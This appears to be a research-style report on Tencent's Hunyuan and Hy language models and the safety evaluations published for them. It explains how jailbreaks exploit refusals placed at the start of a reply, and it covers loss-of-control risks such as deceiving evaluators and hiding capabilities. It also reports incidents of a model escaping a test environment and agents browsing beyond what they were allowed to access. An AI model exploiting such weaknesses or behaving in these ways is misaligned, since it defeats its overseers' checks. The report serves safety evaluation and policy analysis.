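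In *All Languages Matter* (2023), the lab's researchers tested four models on 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages, and all four gave more unsafe answers outside English. Changing the instructions to ChatGPT lowered its share of unsafe answers in the other languages from 19.1% to 9.7%. Hunyuan-Large was trained mainly on Chinese and English text, so its developers would have reason to worry about its safety in other languages.

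A third paper, *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), bears most directly on how Tencent trains Hunyuan. It reports that the usual training examples put the refusal at the start of the reply, so a model learns to decide whether to refuse in its first few words. If a jailbreak gets it past those words, it tends to carry on to the end, because its training included no replies that start out harmful and then stop.

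Their remedy has two parts. In the first, they put a piece of a harmful answer in front of the refusal, so that the model learns to break off. In the second, they take a complete harmful answer and train the model to switch to a refusal after every word of it:

added loss = −Σ log P(refusal begins | request, first t words of the harmful answer)

The sum runs over every position t, so a harmful answer of 200 words trains the model to stop at about 200 points, while an ordinary example does so only at the beginning. The researchers tested the method on models from the Mistral and Meta Llama 3 families against six kinds of attack, and found that it made the models safer without making them noticeably worse at other tasks.

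Hunyuan's developers could have adopted this easily. The Hunyuan-TurboS report lists a contributor named Wenxiang Jiao, the same name as a co-author of all three papers, so one person may have carried the idea across. But the A13B report mentions only classifiers and refusal heuristics. If those heuristics look for a refusal at the start of a reply, they would strengthen the habit that the 2024 paper warns about. The three papers tested other companies' models, so they don't show how well Hunyuan refuses.

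### The model and the product

Outsiders can now measure that without Tencent's help. Tencent released Hy3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and alter the model for almost any purpose, whereas it had released the preview under its own licence. Tencent also publishes guides to training the model further. Running Hy3 takes about eight large graphics processors, which a university or company can rent.

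The result would describe the weights, not Yuanbao. The pre-launch standard applies to a service, which can include filters that block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Somebody who downloads Hy3 gets the model without those filters, so Hy3 could answer many harmful requests on a researcher's own machine while Yuanbao refused them. The opposite could happen if an agent built on Hy3 had access to tools that the bare model lacks.

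Hy3 replies directly unless the user asks for reasoning, and the two modes may differ in safety. Long reasoning can help a model detect a harmful request, but it can also help the model work out what a disguised request means. CAICT found that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful content tripled under attack, which is a reason to test Hy3 in both modes.

Hunyuan-T1's rank in A.S.E and Hy3 Preview's place on SkillTrustBench do not measure how well the models resist harmful requests. A useful jailbreak figure for Hunyuan would come with the version, the mode, the filters in place and the number of attempts per request. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 would be a natural comparison, since Tencent already measured Hy3's usefulness against it.

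## Which frontier-risk evaluations of Hunyuan exist?

Tencent published safety results for Hy4 on 20 November 2026, sixteen days after it launched the model. It released the promised system card and the model's weights the same day, as TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reported. The card gives results on cybersecurity and biological safety, among other areas, according to *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Both are frontier risks, meaning severe harms from the most capable models. The other main frontier risk is that people lose control of an AI system.

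A search in November 2026 covered Tencent's announcements, its Hugging Face page for Hy4 preview, press coverage of the system card, and outside reviews of Chinese developers. It found no earlier system card for a Hunyuan language model and no published test by Tencent of whether a model would deceive its testers or sabotage their work.

### What a developer could publish

In a frontier safety framework, a company states in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. For example, it might decide to withhold a model's weights if people without training could use the model to break into well-protected networks. Setting the threshold early matters because by launch day the company has spent a lot of money and has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable.

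*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, compares companies' policies. Companies typically plan tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, along with some internal and external oversight. At least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

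A framework is only a plan, so a developer also has to publish results. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Reviewers who grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also consider how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance and whether they ran human uplift trials. In an uplift trial, some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference between the groups shows how much the model helps.

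A developer can report such results without giving out instructions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the same month as Hy4's system card, rates another model's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also says that outside evaluations, where applicable, supported its conclusions.

For one biology benchmark, Beam's developers report accuracy over all questions and over only those the model did not refuse. A model that refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 48 of the other 60 correctly would score 48% on the first measure and 80% on the second. For a model with public weights, the 80% is the better guide, because someone who trains away the refusals would probably get closer to it. However, Beam had no tools when it answered the knowledge questions, so these scores are weak evidence of what an agent built on it could do.

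| What a developer could publish | What the search found for Hunyuan |
|---|---|
| A framework with thresholds | None |
| Dangerous-capability results | Cybersecurity and biology, for Hy4 only |
| Tests for deception or sabotage | None |
| Outside testing before release | None, though two of Tencent's own labs audited Hy4 |
| A system card | Hy4 only |

Press accounts of Hy4's card name only two areas, so the card may contain tests that no journalist mentioned.

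### Tencent's tests of Hy4

IT之家 reports that Xuanwu and Keen were among the labs that tested Hy4, and that their audits found no obvious risk from offensive hacking capabilities. Both labs are well qualified, but they belong to Tencent, which wanted to release the model. IT之家 doesn't describe their methods or give any scores, so the audits could have been anything from a brief round of questions to weeks of attempts to attack real software.

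The result also depends on the program around the model, as Tencent Xuanwu Lab found with Atuin. An audit of Hy4 in a simple set-up would therefore probably understate what a skilled attacker could do with it.

According to IT之家, Tencent's filter also left in training examples of how to write a proof of concept, a small program or input that demonstrates a flaw. Attackers need this skill, but the filter targets the next step, turning the flaw into control of a computer. CyberGym's usual test measures the ability to write proofs of concept, so Hy4 might do well on it despite the filter.

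To find out whether the filter works, the labs would need to test Hy4 on that second step, then train it on the missing material and test it again, because anyone who downloads the weights can do that training. If a few days of extra training restored the skill, the filter would protect much less than the audit suggests. The search found no published test of this kind.

Tencent concluded that Hy4 could not make harmful biology experiments meaningfully easier to carry out, according to Sunil and Baptista. UA.News adds that Hy4 has substantial knowledge of biology but is weaker than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments. If the conclusion rests on that weakness, it covers only part of the danger. Someone trying to create a new pathogen would need help designing experiments, but someone following a published method mostly needs help when a step goes wrong, and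 AI has been good at that for some time. By late 2025, four models had beaten human experts on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, according to the research group Concordia AI.

No published safety evaluation was found for Hy4 preview. The known limitations listed in Tencent's model card, *Hy4 Preview*, are that the model reasons for too long and checks its own work too often. Tencent also writes there that it built training data with its own experts, including security experts, based on the work they do. Security work includes breaking into systems, which adds to the doubt about whether the limits on hacking material applied to the preview, though the card doesn't describe the security material.

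In August Tencent said Hy4 preview had helped to develop itself, and called this an early stage of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The claim may be partly marketing. If it is accurate, Tencent should measure how much of the work the model can do alone, because a model that speeds up its own development leaves people less time to check each new version. The search also found no such measurement.

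### Concordia's biological risk index

Concordia AI, based in Beijing and Singapore, has published the most relevant outside measurements of Hunyuan. In late 2025 it launched a platform that tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score. For biology, the first draws on tests such as BioLP-Bench and questions about DNA and protein sequences. The second draws on how often the model refuses harmful biological requests. A model's Risk Index rises with its capability and falls as its safeguards improve. Concordia may weight the scores differently, but a simple version would be:

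risk = capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100

A model with a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 60 would have a risk of 20. The risk would rise to 32 if its successor scored 80 for capability and the same for safety, or if capability stayed at 50 and safety fell to 36. In the first case the developer has built a better model without improving its safeguards, and in the second it has made the safeguards worse.

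Concordia found that Hunyuan's biological risk index had risen steeply over the previous year. Its summary gives no figures for the Hunyuan family and doesn't list the versions it tested. Hunyuan-Large and Hunyuan-A13B are likely candidates because Tencent released them during roughly that period. Hy3 and Hy4 didn't exist yet. The steep rise doesn't necessarily mean the risk is high, since a model that starts near zero can triple its index and still be among the safer ones.

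Better capability is the more likely cause. Concordia found that models with long reasoning scored far higher on capability than others but about the same on safety, and Hunyuan-A13B has a long-reasoning mode. Weak safeguards were also common at the time. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Open-weight models did noticeably worse than closed ones on biological safety but about the same in the other areas.

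Concordia also tried 31 jailbreak methods, and only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for resisting them. If the Hunyuan family took this test, at least one of its models scored 80 or lower, but the summary gives no separate figure for Hunyuan.

The results for other Chinese model families suggest that Tencent could reverse the rise. The cyber, biological and chemical indices for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen spiked early and then declined. Like Tencent, all three developers release open weights and work under China's national rules.

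Concordia measures loss of control less directly, relying partly on an honesty test called MASK, on which 30% of the models scored below 50 out of 100. Dishonesty is a sensible warning sign because a model that misstates its abilities or intentions is hard to supervise. But lying under pressure in a conversation doesn't mean a model will try to escape its operators, and an honest model may still take actions nobody wanted.

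Newer results exist, but the search found none for Hunyuan. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, dates the launch of version 2.0 of the platform to 19 July 2026. An update on 12 August reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. In the 2025 report, the record index had risen by 38% in a year for biology and 50% for loss of control. The much larger rise in August may reflect much stronger models, a change in how Concordia calculates the index, or both. Hy3 came out early enough to appear in the August update, but Hy4 preview came out 16 days too late.

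In May, Concordia had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Tencent seems to fit this pattern, because the dangers it named when it launched Hy4 were cyberattacks and harmful biology, both forms of misuse.

### Comparisons that leave Tencent out

The Chinese state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory could fill part of the gap. It co-wrote a framework with Concordia for managing frontier risks and published test results alongside it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The tests cover seven areas, including strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory sorts risks into three zones: green for models fit for routine use, yellow for models that need stronger protections, and red for models that should not proceed until the danger is under control. The search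 found no Hunyuan result from the laboratory, but that doesn't rule out a test.

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index doesn't cover Tencent at all. Its reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, three of them Chinese:

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
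| DeepSeek | F | F | F |

Tencent would probably have received an F for risk assessment as well, because the search found no dangerous-capability results that it had published by June. Hy4's card would now help its grade. The reviewers also credited Alibaba with a two-layer strategy, in which its model developers and its security team both work on safety. Tencent might have earned similar credit if it had documented how its labs work with the Hunyuan team.

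Companies outside China also got low grades. Mistral, a French company, came last, and xAI, an American one, also failed. Even the companies with the best grades had weakened earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. A published framework is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do under pressure, although without one, outsiders have no commitments to hold the company to.

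A wider count by the research firm SemiAnalysis does include Tencent. It covers 857 models that nine Chinese companies released from 2021 to 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The total probably includes many small variants of the same model, which would make the share look lower than if each family counted once. The article gives no separate figure for Tencent.

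The timing is more worrying than the total. For 22 of the 31 models, the result came after launch, when people may already have downloaded the weights. Tencent's timing was better with Hy4, since it published the card on the day it released the weights, although customers had already been using the model for more than two weeks.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. The accounts of Hy4's card mention cyber and biological risks.

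*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews what developers disclose about technical safeguards. It marks all five techniques it lists as "No Mention" for HunyuanVideo, Tencent's video generator. This is weak evidence about frontier risk, because a video generator is more likely to produce fake or abusive footage than to help with a weapon. But it suggests that the thin documentation extended beyond Tencent's language models.

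### Pledges and rules

In December 2024 Tencent was one of 17 companies that signed a safety pledge organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*, which cites a study by Concordia. The signatories promised, among other things, to set up dedicated safety teams, run red-team tests and strengthen data security.

Xuanwu's and Keen's audits of Hy4 are the first public evidence found in this search that Tencent has red-teamed one of its own language models. They came nearly two years after the pledge. The promises in that account don't require a company to publish results or name a danger that would stop a release. Concordia's study also examined 13 Chinese frontier developers up to June 2025. Nine had published technical reports, three gave specific safety results, and none covered loss of control or chemical,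 biological and nuclear misuse.

The commitments companies made around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 are more demanding, because signatories agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks. The search found no record that Tencent joined them. Signing would not have guaranteed compliance, since AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that other signatories' record was patchy.

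In September 2026, China's TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control in some detail. According to The Indian Express, the risks it identifies include models that take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their capabilities or get around safety controls.

Tencent could turn each of these into a test. Testers can look for hidden capabilities by briefly training a model on a task it seems bad at. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably had the skill already. They can look for deception by comparing how the model behaves when a test is obvious and when it resembles ordinary work.

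SemiAnalysis points out that the framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to a model's capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also described the previous edition as non-binding, but thought it might preview later standards. This is starting to happen for agents. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a policy that three Chinese government bodies issued in May 2026 requires developers to improve how well they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety.

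The unintended browsing that Tencent disclosed in October was a small problem of this type. Researchers found that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. Tencent said its review found no deliberate targeting or coordination, and promised tighter control and monitoring of agents' internet access. Even if Hunyuan was not involved, the incident shows that testing the model alone isn't enough. Whether an agent visits sites it shouldn't also depends on the permissions and tools its operator gives it, and Tencent runs its Hy models in its own agents.

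Official priorities may explain why Tencent hasn't published more. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

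### Are the gaps defensible?

Tencent could argue that Hunyuan does not need more testing because Hy4 trails the strongest models overall, but Hy4 is near the front of the models that anyone can download. In a press release for a smaller model, Hy4 flash, Tencent (2026) says that Hy4 ranks second among Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and first among open-source models on the Agent Arena leaderboard.

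A better version of the argument is that publishing Hy4 adds little to what criminals can do if they can already download an equally capable model. Tencent's blind test of Hy4 preview supports this to some extent. Its experts preferred the preview on 95 of 203 engineering tasks and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

But every developer can say this about the others, and then nobody tests. In the same month that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights as a precaution, Tencent released the preview's weights with no safety results, though its own experts judged the model to be about as good as GLM-5.3. The preview also came out about level with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had got past the barriers of a UK government test environment in August, according to The Standard. Engineering skill doesn't show how a model would behave in that environment, so the preview may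 be safer than Kimi K3, but neither Tencent's customers nor its critics can know without a test.

Another defence is that Chinese rules give companies more reason to control content than to test for severe harm. SemiAnalysis notes that the binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users. This helps explain the gap but is a weaker excuse for it, because Moonshot and Z.ai took extra precautions against hacking under the same rules.

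Tencent has probably also run tests that it hasn't published. Its specialists tested Hy4 before the launch, but the system card appeared only later. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of which dangerous questions a model answers well could help people misuse it. Publishing scores and a description of the method would be much less risky, and would let a hospital or university that builds on Hy4 judge the tests for itself.

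Private testing is a weaker safeguard for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies when somebody finds a problem. Hugging Face counted 2,123 downloads of Hy4 preview in a month, which is not many, but someone needs only one copy to remove the refusals and share the modified model.

Open weights help defenders. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI agents in July, after more restricted American models had proved less useful. That is a good reason to release capable models, and developers can still test them first.

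For now, the size of Hy4 preview also gives some protection, because Tencent's instructions for running it use eight graphics processors, more than most amateurs can afford. But Hy4 flash, released less than three months later, uses 12 billion parameters at a time instead of 49 billion, and Tencent says it slightly outperforms the preview. IT之家 counts Hy4 flash among Tencent's open models. No published safety evaluation of it was found.
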